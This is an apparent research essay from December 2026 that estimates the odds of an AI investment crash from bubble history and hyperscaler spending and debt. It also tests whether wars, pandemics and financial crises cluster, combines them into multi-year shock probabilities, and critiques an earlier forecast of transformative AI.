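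Goldfarb and Kirsch started from technologies instead of share prices. They compared 58 major innovations (the publisher's description gives 88, over 150 years) to see which produced bubbles and which did not. Four factors made a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how the technology would make money, shares in companies focused on that technology, a story investors could easily believe, and many inexperienced investors.

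AI has at least three of the four features. Nobody knows how much it will earn, its story is easy to tell, and since November 2026 anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. The sample is less useful for estimating the chance that a boom, once begun, ends in a crash. It includes technologies that never had a boom, so the share with bubbles would measure how often a new technology produces both a boom and a bust, but the AI boom has already happened.

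### Perez's theory of crashes as turning points

The economist Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that crashes are a regular stage in how economies absorb new technologies. She identifies five revolutions since 1771: factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each lasts about half a century. In the first phase, which she calls installation, investors put so much money into the new infrastructure that prices no longer reflect profits. A crash then brings a recession and pressure for reform. If governments respond well, a deployment phase follows, in which the technology spreads through the economy and growth is steadier.

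Perez's theory explains why railways and fibre-optic cables were useful long after their shareholders had lost their money. It is much less useful for dating a crash, because it rests on five cases and Perez chose the boundaries between periods in hindsight. Her turning points last from about two years after the British railway mania to over a decade in the United States after 1929. The panic of 1873 is not one of them, even though it ended one of the largest railway booms ever. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that major technologies do not necessarily produce bubbles, which is hard to reconcile with a regular sequence.

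It is also unclear where AI fits in the theory. If AI is a sixth revolution, the theory implies that a crash is still to come. If AI is part of the information revolution, whose crash came in 2000, the theory gives no particular reason to expect another. Perez has argued that AI is part of the information revolution, so people who cite her to predict an AI crash are going further than she does.

### Shares or bank debt

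When shareholders lose money, the loss mostly stops with them. A bank that makes a bad loan still owes money to its own depositors and lenders, so it may have to call in other loans or sell assets quickly, which lowers prices and causes losses at other banks. The same loss can therefore do far more harm if the investment was financed by bank loans rather than shares.

The four famous crashes differed in how much they involved debt and banks. After March 2000, shareholders lost about $5 trillion and telecoms companies defaulted on large debts, but mutual funds, pension funds and insurers held much of that debt, and the banks absorbed their share. The recession of 2001 lasted eight months. In 1873 a bank was at the centre of the railway boom, and the American downturn that followed lasted until 1879. The railway share crash of the 1840s fell between those of 2000 and 1873, because shareholders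 often borrowed to pay their instalments. The 1929 crash began in shares, many of them bought on credit, and became a disaster when thousands of banks failed over the next four years.

The dot-com crash was not a major shock by the standard of 2008, though the panic of 1873 probably was. Whether an AI crash would be a major shock depends on who is lending to AI companies.

### The AI boom in December 2026

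Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the largest operators of very large data centres, spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from their guidance that they planned to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. That is about 2.3% of American GDP, though some of it is spent abroad. Relative to the economy, the boom is already larger than the telecoms boom, but less than half the size of either railway boom. Spending by the four companies has almost tripled since 2024. The boom took off after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so it has lasted four years, about as long as the internet boom had by 1999.

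The largest change in 2026 is in how companies pay for this investment. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more cash than the companies invested. In the same months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion and they invested $497 billion, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $19 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

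Hyperscalers are borrowing to fund part of their AI spending. They issued over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), and were on course for more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. They also borrow off their balance sheets. Including such commitments, the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' exposure to AI above $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become more selective about data-centre deals.

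Revenue is growing, but perhaps not fast enough to cover the investment. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter. In early December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was almost 20% below its internal target, according to the German article *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026). Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, so a shortfall at OpenAI could soon become a problem for Oracle. The consultancy Bain estimates that the industry needs $6 trillion a year in revenue by 2031 to pay for the computing it expects to need, according to ServerNews' *МВФ* (2026).

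Chip shares have already crashed by the 40% definition. On 25 November the main American index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record, and the broader, technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 briefly fell 20% below its October peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The fall took the chip index back only to roughly its April level, because it had risen by some 75% between April and June.

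Rising interest rates are one cause of the sell-off, as they were of the one in 1845. An analyst at the Japanese bank MUFG told The Irish Times that higher rates were undermining confidence in how companies finance the AI expansion (*US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again the following week (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026).

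*IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the IMF warned that an AI-led fall in markets could spread to the whole economy. The IMF was particularly worried about AI companies that invest in, lend to and buy from one another, since trouble at one could damage many. It also said that stress tests showed the banking system could withstand a severe recession.

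The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread. But it also found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, even after weeks of falling prices. This is modest evidence that losses on AI shares can still occur without spreading to other markets, as in 2000, but it doesn't show what would happen if a large borrower defaulted. The interest rate on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had risen to almost 18%, which means that lenders think default is a serious possibility.

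A fall in share prices alone could do more damage than in most past booms because AI companies make up so much of the market. In *All chips in!*, Bank of England staff put AI-related shares at about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A 40% fall in those shares would lower the index by almost 18% even if every other share held its value.

### Would spending fall as far as prices?

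In both railway booms, investment fell by a larger percentage than share prices did, and for electric utilities it fell by almost as much. Investment clearly fell less than share prices only in the internet boom.

Railway companies depended on outside money because they had little income until their lines opened. Today's largest spenders have profitable businesses in advertising, retail and software. The four hyperscalers generate about $660 billion a year in operating cash at the early 2026 rate. That would cover about nine tenths of their planned 2026 spending if they borrowed nothing and paid nothing to shareholders. For 2027, Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend $1,163 billion and to fall $163 billion short of covering it, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They would have to cut spending by about 14% to close that gap without borrowing.

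Meta's shares lost over three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, partly because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality. Its capital spending rose by about two thirds in 2022 and fell by only 12% in 2023.

The main weakness of this argument is that companies can choose to cut spending however much cash they have. If AI revenue disappoints, managers will have less reason to build. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its latest results. Some of the cash comes from AI companies that rent computing power with investors' money, and it would disappear if those investors left. Companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle have much less to fall back on than Microsoft. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England expected spending on AI infrastructure to exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it funded with outside money. If that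 happens, a loss of outside funding would hurt far more than it would have in 2026.

A crash could also cut spending on computing by more than it cut the amount of computing bought, because prices could fall too. Nvidia keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, which leaves it plenty of room to lower prices in a slump. If spending fell by 30% and the price of computing by 20%, buyers would get 12.5% less computing. Data centres built before the crash would keep running, probably under new owners, as the railways did. But AI chips last perhaps five or six years, whereas rails last for decades, so a long slump would eventually shrink the stock of computing power.

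### The chance within five and ten years

A simple estimate uses the 53% crash rate for the first two years and the normal rate of 14% per two years after that. The chance of no crash in five years is 0.475 × 0.86^1.5, or 38%, so the chance of a price crash is 62% within five years and, by the same method, 74% within ten. These figures are for AI companies as a wider group, including the hyperscalers, because chip shares have already crashed. That group is more diversified than a single industry, which lowers the risk, but it is already well into a sell-off and is issuing large amounts of new shares and debt. Greenwood and colleagues found that share issuance helps to predict which booms will crash. A fair range is 45% to 80% within five years and 60% to 90% within ten.

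No systematic count shows how often a price crash leads to a spending crash. Spending crashed in all four famous cases, but they became famous partly for that reason, and the hyperscalers' cash flows suggest a lower share, perhaps a little over half. On that estimate, the chance that yearly spending on AI computing falls by at least a quarter is about 35% within five years (range 20% to 50%) and about 40% within ten (range 25% to 60%). These estimates are less certain than those for prices because they also depend on a judgement about how often price crashes lead to spending crashes.

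A crash like the one in 2000 could slow AI considerably without being a major shock. A crash that spread through lenders to several large economies would be a major shock, but the 20% estimate for global financial crises already covers most of that risk, so adding a separate estimate for such a crash would count most of the risk twice.

Most of the risk comes early in the decade. In the four famous booms, investment bottomed out two to seven years after share prices peaked. If the present sell-off is the beginning of the end of this boom, spending would probably start to fall in 2027 or 2028, which is also when AI would take over AI research under the faster forecasts.

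## Do wars, pandemics and financial crises come together?

The estimates so far treat great-power wars, severe pandemics and global financial crises as separate risks, but one can cause another. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the share prices of AI companies, and a deep depression could bring more aggressive governments to power. If the three tend to occur together, a decade is more likely to pass without any of them, but a decade with one is more likely to have another.

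### Sixteen decades since 1870

The table lists each event under the decade it began in. The wars are those on Siverson and Ward's list, with the border battles of 1938–39 merged into the Second World War. The pandemics each killed over 0.1% of the world's population. The financial crises are the five since 1880 on Bordo and Landon-Lane's 2010 list, plus the transatlantic crisis of 1873.

| Decade | Great-power war | Severe pandemic | Global financial crisis | Kinds |
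|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870s | Franco-Prussian, 1870 | – | 1873 | 2 |
| 1880s | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1890s | – | – | 1890 | 1 |
| 1900s | Russo-Japanese, 1904 | – | 1907 | 2 |
| 1910s | First World War, 1914 | influenza, 1918 | 1914 | 3 |
| 1920s | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1930s | Second World War, 1939 | – | 1931 | 2 |
| 1940s | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1950s | Korean, 1950 | – | – | 1 |
| 1960s to 1990s | – | – | – | 0 in each |
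| 2000s | – | – | 2007 | 1 |
| 2010s | – | – | – | 0 |
| 2020s, to 2026 | – | COVID-19, 2020 | – | 1 |

Wars began in five of the 16 decades, severe pandemics in two and financial crises in six. If the three kinds of event were independent, the chance that a decade had none of them would be 11/16 × 14/16 × 10/16, or about 38%, which is six decades out of 16. The same method gives the other expected counts. The last two columns repeat the analysis with ten-year blocks that start in years ending in 5.

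| Kinds in the decade | 1870s to 2020s | Expected if independent | 1865–74 to 2015–24 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.6 |
| One | 4 | 7.2 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Two | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Three | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

More calendar decades have none of these events, and more have several, than would be expected if the events were independent. That pattern is consistent with clustering, but it almost disappears when the boundaries are moved by five years. The panic of 1914 and the influenza of 1918 then fall in different ten-year blocks, as do the banking crises of 1931 and the war of 1939.

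The most suggestive overlap is between wars and financial crises. Four of the five calendar decades with a new great-power war also had a global financial crisis. If the crisis decades had fallen at random, the expected overlap would be 1.9 decades, and an overlap of four or more would happen 3.6% of the time. But wars and crises were both more common before 1950 than after, so they would overlap somewhat even if neither affected the other. Shuffling the decades separately within each half of the period raises that probability to 12.5%.

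With so few events, a real link could also easily go undetected. Suppose a financial crisis doubled the chance of a great-power war in the same decade. With five war decades and six crisis decades out of 16, an overlap of four or more would still appear only about 22% of the time. A link with pandemics would be even harder to detect, because there were only two. The 1910s had all three kinds of event, but this is not very surprising, since the chance of at least one such decade in 16 would be about one in five even if the three were independent.

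### Falls in output, country by country

National economic statistics give many more cases. *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) used long records of output for 36 countries and consumer spending for 24 to find every fall of at least 10%, from peak to trough, in output or spending per person. In a normal year, a country had about a 3.6% chance of entering such a fall. On average, the falls lasted three and a half years and reached 21% to 22%.

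This table shows how they cluster. It includes a few countries with shorter records, and the world war rows include countries that did not fight.

| Period | Falls in output | Average size | Falls in consumption | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 45 | 16% | 21 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% | 20 | 24% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% | 11 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% | 18 | 21% |
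| Spanish Civil War and late 1930s | 5 | 16% | 3 | 23% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% | 23 | 34% |
| After the Second World War, to 2006 | 30 | 17% | 38 | 18% |

The two world wars and the Depression account for 74 of the 169 falls in output, or 44%. More than half of the falls came between 1914 and 1945, which is less than a quarter of the period. Only six of the 30 falls after 1945 were in the rich countries of the OECD, and two of those were the American and British slumps that followed the Second World War.

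Economic contractions were about twice as deep, on average, in countries at war. Barro and Ursúa matched falls in output with falls in consumption and found 112 pairs. In the 31 cases where the country was fighting, output fell by an average of 27% and consumption by 32%. In the other 81, the averages were 13% and 15%. But *Crisis Risk and Risk Management* (Stulz, 2023) cites a study of wars since 1918 that found output had not fallen in 24 of 88 cases.

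A newer dataset reviewed by Stulz gives a similar ranking of causes. It covers 102 sharp one-year falls in output in 20 advanced economies since 1870. Of these, 43 came from wars, 35 from banking crises and nine from COVID-19, while 15 are unexplained. Output per person fell by an average of 19.5% in the war cases and 8.8% in the banking cases.

It is harder to say how many falls the 1918 influenza caused. In 2008 Barro and Ursúa wrote only that the slumps of the early 1920s might reflect it. A year later, Marketplace (2009) reported, they ranked it as the fourth-worst global economic event since 1870 and attributed 13 of 158 depressions to it. But the slumps of the early 1920s also came just after the largest war in history until then, while governments were cutting military spending. British output, for example, didn't fall during the war but had dropped by 19% by 1921. National totals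 can't separate the effects of the pandemic from those of the war's end, because both happened in the same two years.

These data cover many countries but only a few independent events. When Barro and Ursúa estimated how disasters affect share returns, they treated each country's record as separate evidence, though they acknowledged that wars, financial crises and epidemics cross borders. The Second World War produced 25 of the output falls, but a forecaster of global shocks would count it as one event.

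### Clustering within each kind

Clauset found that the gaps between interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 fit a Poisson process. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found the same for interstate conflicts worldwide, counted together regardless of which states were fighting. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) tested whether conflicts since 1500 with more than 25,000 casualties were equally likely in any period of the same length, and whether one gap could predict the next. It found no sign that the tendency to start big wars had risen or fallen.

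The main evidence against the Poisson model comes from Coulson, who rejected it using a larger catalogue of wars. All of these tests cover wars in general. Great-power wars are too few to test separately, and even if wars overall occurred at random, particular ones, such as the two world wars, could still be linked.

The six pandemics since 1880 show no clustering. The gaps between them were 29, 39, 11, 41 and 11 years, which is slightly more regular than a Poisson process would typically produce, but five gaps are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

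Banking crises clearly cluster. In a dataset of 18 developed countries described by Stulz, eight entered a crisis in 1931 and 11 in 2008, compared with an average of less than one a year. A country is also more likely to have a crisis when other countries' economies are overheating. In a model that accounts for conditions abroad, the estimated chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

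### The panic of July 1914

Shocks can come close together because one causes another, because they share a cause, or by coincidence. Counting shocks doesn't show which of these happened, but the history of a particular case sometimes does.

The order of events in 1914 is unusually clear. The financial historian Richard Roberts describes it in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, an article for the LBMA, the London gold market's trade body. Investors hardly reacted to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June, because diplomats had defused Balkan crises in each of the previous three summers. They panicked after Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. As each stock exchange closed, investors sold in the nearest one still open, which spread the panic across Europe, according to NatWest Group's *August 1914*.

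The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, for the first time, and stayed shut for five months. Banks began paying customers in £5 notes instead of gold coins, and people queued at the Bank of England to change them for gold. Within days the Bank raised its interest rate from 3% to 10%. About 50 countries had bank runs or stock market slumps, and Roberts calls the crisis the most extensive and acute global financial crisis ever.

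Britain declared war on 4 August 1914, during a bank holiday that the government had extended to four days to gain time. The government printed small banknotes to replace gold coins and let debtors postpone payments. It extended the postponement twice, because every defeat at the front revived fears of a bank run. Support for the financial system eventually came to about £200 million, or 9% of GDP, and no major bank failed.

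The prospect of war caused the crisis, and the war then prolonged it. A last-minute peace in August would have come too late to prevent the panic, so forecasters should allow for a war scare causing a financial crisis even if war is averted.

The other great-power wars had weaker links to financial crises. The Russo-Japanese War, the Second World War and the Korean War all began without a global banking panic. After the Franco-Prussian War, France paid Germany five billion francs, which helped feed the boom that collapsed in Vienna and Berlin in 1873. In the United States, *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914* calls the panic of 1873 an after-effect of the Civil War, though heavy borrowing by railways is a more direct explanation.

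One in five great-power wars since 1870 therefore immediately set off a global financial crisis. The chance would probably be higher in a war between the United States and China, because they are the two largest economies and AI-related shares make up so much of the American stock market. About one in two is a reasonable guess, though the historical record can't confirm it.

### Influenza and the armies

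The First World War could have helped create the 1918 influenza virus or helped spread it. The evidence that it helped create the virus is weak. *Death from 1918 pandemic influenza during the First World War* describes a theory that the virus emerged at Étaples, a crowded British army base on the French coast. The base was near farms with pigs, ducks and geese, and near marshes full of migratory birds. Soldiers there had a similar illness in the winter of 1916–17.

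*Back to the Future* favours the American Midwest as the origin of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Army camps in Kansas reported severe influenza in March 1918, and the paper suggests that troopships then took it to France. But the same symptoms had apparently appeared in New York before Kansas, and one researcher inferred that soldiers might have brought the virus to New York from Europe. *The ‘Spanish’ influenza pandemic* disputes this because American troops were travelling in the opposite direction.

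There is better evidence that the war spread the disease. Earlier pandemics had mostly followed trade routes, according to *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, whereas in 1918 governments were moving millions of soldiers and civilians around the world. Trenches were unhealthy, and censors in the countries at war kept newspapers from reporting how bad the disease was. Influenza killed more Americans than the war did, according to *Combating an invisible enemy*.

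The 1918 influenza pandemic began during the First World War, but the timing alone is weak evidence that war causes pandemics. Great powers were at war with each other for about 15 of the years since 1880. If influenza and coronavirus pandemics arrive at 4.1% a year regardless of war, the chance that at least one would begin during those 15 years is 45%. For pandemics that killed over 0.1% of humanity, the chance is 18%. The other five pandemics since 1880 all began when no great powers were fighting each other. The 1918 pandemic would most likely have happened without the war but killed fewer people, so war seems to affect how severe pandemics are more than how often they happen.

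### From the Depression to the Second World War

The argument that the Depression helped cause the Second World War rests mainly on Germany. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after output had collapsed and banks had failed. Hitler became chancellor six months later. Stulz cites research by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch which found that support for far-right parties generally rises after financial crises.

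But depression did not usually lead to aggression. In Barro and Ursúa's data, output per person fell by 28% in Germany, 29% in the United States and 35% in Canada. Neither output nor consumption fell by as much as 10% during the Depression in Italy or Japan, Germany's later allies. Mussolini had taken power in 1922, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The 2008 financial crisis was also global, and no great-power war has broken out in the 18 years since.

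The First World War was also a common cause of the Depression and the Second World War. It left war debts and reparations that weakened the international financial system, and Germany came out of it with lost territory and a grievance. Without that legacy, the Depression might have been milder and German voters less open to a party that promised to overturn the peace settlement. The Depression probably made the Second World War more likely, but only in combination with existing problems. The effect took eight years, so a similar one could easily fall outside a short takeoff window.

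### The years 2020 to 2023

COVID-19 was the only major shock in these years, but its links to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the bank failures of March 2023 are informative.

The Covid-19 pandemic could have caused a financial crisis. In March 2020 even the market for American government bonds seized up, and the Federal Reserve bought over a trillion dollars of bonds within about a month. Stulz thinks the overwhelming response by governments and central banks prevented much greater economic damage, and that such responses make a shock less likely to turn into a financial crisis.

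Government spending in response to the pandemic, disrupted supply chains and then the war in Ukraine all pushed up prices, which led to the interest rate rises that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. The pandemic and the war therefore both contributed to the bank's collapse, although poor management mattered more.

The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 may have contributed to the panic of 1907 in a similar way. British insurers had to pay claims of up to $200 million, and gold flowed out of Britain. The Bank of England responded by raising interest rates, which tightened credit in the United States. Citing a history of the panic, Stulz warns against giving the earthquake too much weight.

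There is no good evidence that the pandemic caused the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 and had been fighting in eastern Ukraine ever since. The timing looks coincidental, as does that of the mild influenza pandemic of 2009, which began during the recession that followed the 2008 crisis.

### Polycrises and the case for independence

The events of 2020–2023 made "polycrisis" a popular word. *Understanding polycrisis* uses it only for crises that feed one another and do more harm together than they would separately, not for crises that merely coincide. Its example is 2008, when financial stress combined with limited oil supplies and strained food production to cause bankruptcies, higher food prices and unrest. Stulz accepts that crises can interact but points out that many of the dangers listed as part of today's polycrisis may never materialise, and that at some times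 in the past the list would have looked worse.

A study by Louis Delannoy and colleagues, the largest recent attempt to measure such links, counts how often two shocks, such as a flood and a currency crisis, struck the same country in the same year. It covers 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. These pairs became more common until about 2000 and then levelled off. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) calls the clustering statistically significant. However, the study compares the number of pairs with a theoretical maximum, not with the number that independent shocks would produce, and better reporting of disasters probably explains part of the rise. The study is also weak evidence about major shocks, since it counts individual floods and terrorist attacks and ends just before COVID-19.

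One team of AI forecasters takes the opposite view. They estimated the chance of transformative AI by the early 2040s by multiplying the chances of avoiding a severe war, a pandemic, a depression and other obstacles. A critic objected that this counted the same trouble several times, because the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War were parts of one causal chain. The team replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of roughly the past century looked fairly independent to them.

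Great-power wars, pandemics and financial crises have mostly occurred independently since 1945. No great-power war helped cause the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2020 or the financial crisis of 2008, and none of these events helped cause another. Between 1914 and 1945, however, the First World War caused a financial panic and made the 1918 influenza pandemic deadlier, and the Great Depression helped bring on the Second World War.

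The team also said that they had estimated each probability on the condition that the other shocks did not happen. If they did this correctly, they can multiply the chances of avoiding each shock even when the shocks are linked, because the chance of avoiding both a war and a financial crisis is the chance of no war times the chance of no crisis if there is no war. But historical rates are not conditional in this way, because they include crises that wars caused, such as the one in 1914.

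It is reasonable to treat pandemics as independent of wars and financial crises. Wars and financial crises are not independent of each other. Within a decade, most of the risk comes from war causing a financial crisis rather than the reverse, because a threat of war can close markets in a week, while a depression takes years to change what governments do.

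## How likely is at least one major shock in five, ten or fifteen years?

The chance of at least one major shock is about 22% over the next five years, 39% over ten and 52% over fifteen. These figures combine the ten-year estimates above of 15% for a great-power war, 17% for a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 and 20% for a global financial crisis at least as severe as that of 2008. They are slightly lower than they would be if the three shocks were independent, because a war can set off a financial crisis.

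### Adding up the rates

The ten-year probabilities of 15% for war, 17% for pandemics and 20% for financial crises convert to annual rates of 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.2%, using the same method as for the Taiwan forecasts. If the three kinds of shock are independent, these rates add up to 5.7% a year, which gives a 44% chance of at least one shock in ten years (1 − 0.85 × 0.83 × 0.80).

The table uses the ranges already given for pandemics and financial crises. For war, the low estimate of 7% is the bottom of the Taiwan range, 5%, plus two percentage points for all other pairs of great powers. The high estimate of 33% is the probability if the average rate since 1816 still applies.

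| Shock | Estimate | Annual rate | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | low | 0.7% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| | central | 1.6% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| | high | 4.0% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| Severe pandemic | low | 0.8% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| | central | 1.9% | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| | high | 3.6% | 16% | 30% | 41% |
| Global financial crisis | low | 1.1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| | central | 2.2% | 11% | 20% | 28% |
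| | high | 4.3% | 19% | 35% | 48% |
| At least one, if independent | low | 2.6% | 12% | 23% | 32% |
| | central | 5.7% | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| | high | 11.9% | 45% | 70% | 83% |

The bottom rows exaggerate the uncertainty because they assume that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the usual way to combine them is to square each rate's distance from its central value, add the squares and take the square root. That gives a ten-year probability of 32% to 61%. The errors may not be entirely unrelated, since all three estimates rely on past frequencies.

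### Which input matters most

Raising the war estimate from low to high, with the others at their central values, raises the ten-year chance of at least one major shock from 38% to 56%. Doing the same with the financial estimate raises it from 37% to 54%, and with the pandemic estimate from 37% to 52%. Because these effects are similar in size, better evidence about only one kind of shock would narrow the overall range by just a few points.

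The definition of a major shock affects the total more. If we counted all ten of Reinhart and Rogoff's waves of banking crises, including those that mostly affected poorer countries, the financial estimate would be 50% and the total 65%. Counting every influenza and coronavirus pandemic since 1880 would raise the total to 55%, and counting only pandemics as deadly as that of 1918 would lower it to 34%. Two forecasters who accept every rate in the table could therefore differ by 30 points because they disagree about which events are large enough to count.

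Other events, such as a huge volcanic eruption or a cyberattack on power grids, could also count as major shocks. Adding one more kind of event that happens once a century would raise the 39% to about 45%.

### What dependence does

Suppose that over a decade a war has an 8% chance, a pandemic 15% and a financial crisis 25%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.75, or 41%. However they are linked, the chance is at least 25%, the largest of the three probabilities, and at most 48%, their sum. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

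| How the shocks are linked | At least one | Two or more kinds | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same decade | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 41% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Rarer kinds strike only in decades that also have the commoner ones | 25% | 15% | 8% |

The average number of kinds of shock per decade is 0.48 in every row because it is the sum of the three probabilities. Clustering concentrates the shocks in fewer decades without changing that average.

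With the central estimates of 15%, 17% and 20%, the chance of at least one shock in a decade must be between 20% and 52%, but the historical evidence on whether shocks come together makes the extremes implausible. The only link strong enough to matter within a decade is that a war can set off a financial crisis. If half of great-power wars did so, about 0.8 percentage points of the 2.2% annual rate for financial crises would be crises set off by wars we had already counted. The combined rate would then fall from 5.7% to 4.9% a year, which gives the figures at the start of this section of 22% for five years, 39% for ten and 52% for fifteen. The chance of two or more kinds of shock in a decade would rise from 8% to about 12%.

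This correction makes sense because the 20% for financial crises comes from a record that includes crises caused by war, such as the panic of July 1914. If the 20% covered only peacetime crises, 44% would be the right figure.

### Counting windows since 1870

We can check these estimates against the historical record without a formula by taking every 5-, 10- and 15-year window in the period and counting those in which at least one shock began. We use the same 13 events as in the clustering test above. They began in 12 different years, since a war and a financial crisis both began in 1914.

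| Period | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–2025 | 51 of 152 (34%) | 82 of 147 (56%) | 98 of 142 (69%) |
| 1870–1945 only | 36 of 72 (50%) | 53 of 67 (79%) | 60 of 62 (97%) |
| 1946–2025 only | 15 of 76 (20%) | 21 of 71 (30%) | 24 of 66 (36%) |
| Estimate for the future | 22% | 39% | 52% |

The estimated probabilities fall between those implied by the post-war record and by the whole record. They are close to the post-war figure for five years and well above it for fifteen. The post-war figures are low largely because no shock on the list began in the 56 years from 1951 to 2006. Banks in rich countries had no crises in the first two decades of that period, when they were under controls that governments have since lifted, and for most of it China could not have invaded Taiwan. A combined rate of 4.9% a year would have produced about four shocks in the 80 years since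 1945. There were three, so the estimate is fairly close to recent experience.

The 147 ten-year windows overlap heavily, so they contain little more information than 16 separate decades. The count includes only shocks that began inside a window, so 1940 to 1949 counts as quiet even though the Second World War continued for more than half of it.

Macroeconomic data give a similar order of magnitude. In Barro and Ursúa's records, the annual chance of a 10% fall in output or consumption is 3.6%, which comes to 31% over ten years. Unlike the other estimates, this includes disasters confined to one country and leaves out events that did less economic damage. Neither the 2008 crisis nor COVID-19 cut American output by close to 10%. The newer dataset that Stulz reviews is more useful for checking that no large cause is missing, since wars, banking crises and COVID-19 explain 85% of its falls in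 output.

### A forecast of AI that included shocks

Most forecasts of AI progress give no probability for a war, a pandemic or a crash. The best-known exception is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which it sets at $25 an hour. It estimates a 0.4% chance of this by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps.

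Three of the ten steps were avoiding derailment by war (70% likely), by pandemics (90%) and by a severe depression (95%). Multiplying these gives 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.5985, so the chance of at least one derailment by 2043 is about 40%. Over roughly 20 years, this is equivalent to 1 − √0.5985, or about 23% per decade.

These are chances that a shock happens and also pushes transformative AGI past the deadline. The paper gives the two parts separately for most of them:

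| Shock | Chance within about 20 years | Chance that it delays AGI past 2042 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Natural pandemic like that of 1918 | 18% | about 28% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3%, before allowing for AI | – | 5% |
| Depression | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The 28% is 5% divided by 18%. In the row for engineered pandemics, the probability of a delay is higher than the 3% probability of such a pandemic implied by earlier forecasts. This is possible only because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would make these pandemics more likely than those forecasts implied.

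If we ignore delay, their four chances of a shock combine to about 57% over 20 years, or 35% a decade. That is close to the 39% above, though their inputs were quite different.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their war estimate mainly on Taiwan. In 2021, six highly rated forecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, which extrapolates to 36% over fifteen. In polls of international relations experts taken over three years, an average of about 8% of respondents expected China to use force in the following year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated this to 71% over fifteen years. That step is weak, because the share of experts who expect an event is not its probability. If every expert thought the risk was 8%, none of them would predict an attack. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower numbers, about 30% for Taiwan and 10%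 for a global war, but raised the total to 40% because they expected progress in AI to make war more likely.

The pandemic estimate is too high for a different reason. It takes a 1% annual chance of another pandemic like 1918 from Marani and colleagues, whose estimate for the present is 0.25%. The 1% rate is close to what they calculate would happen if new diseases emerged three times as often. At the present rate, the chance over 20 years is 5%, not 18%. The same table in the paper lists a 66.8% chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 within 20 years, at 2% a year, but that is the chance of avoiding one (0.98^20 = 0.668). The chance of having one is 33%. This mistake doesn't affect the final estimate, which uses the 18%.

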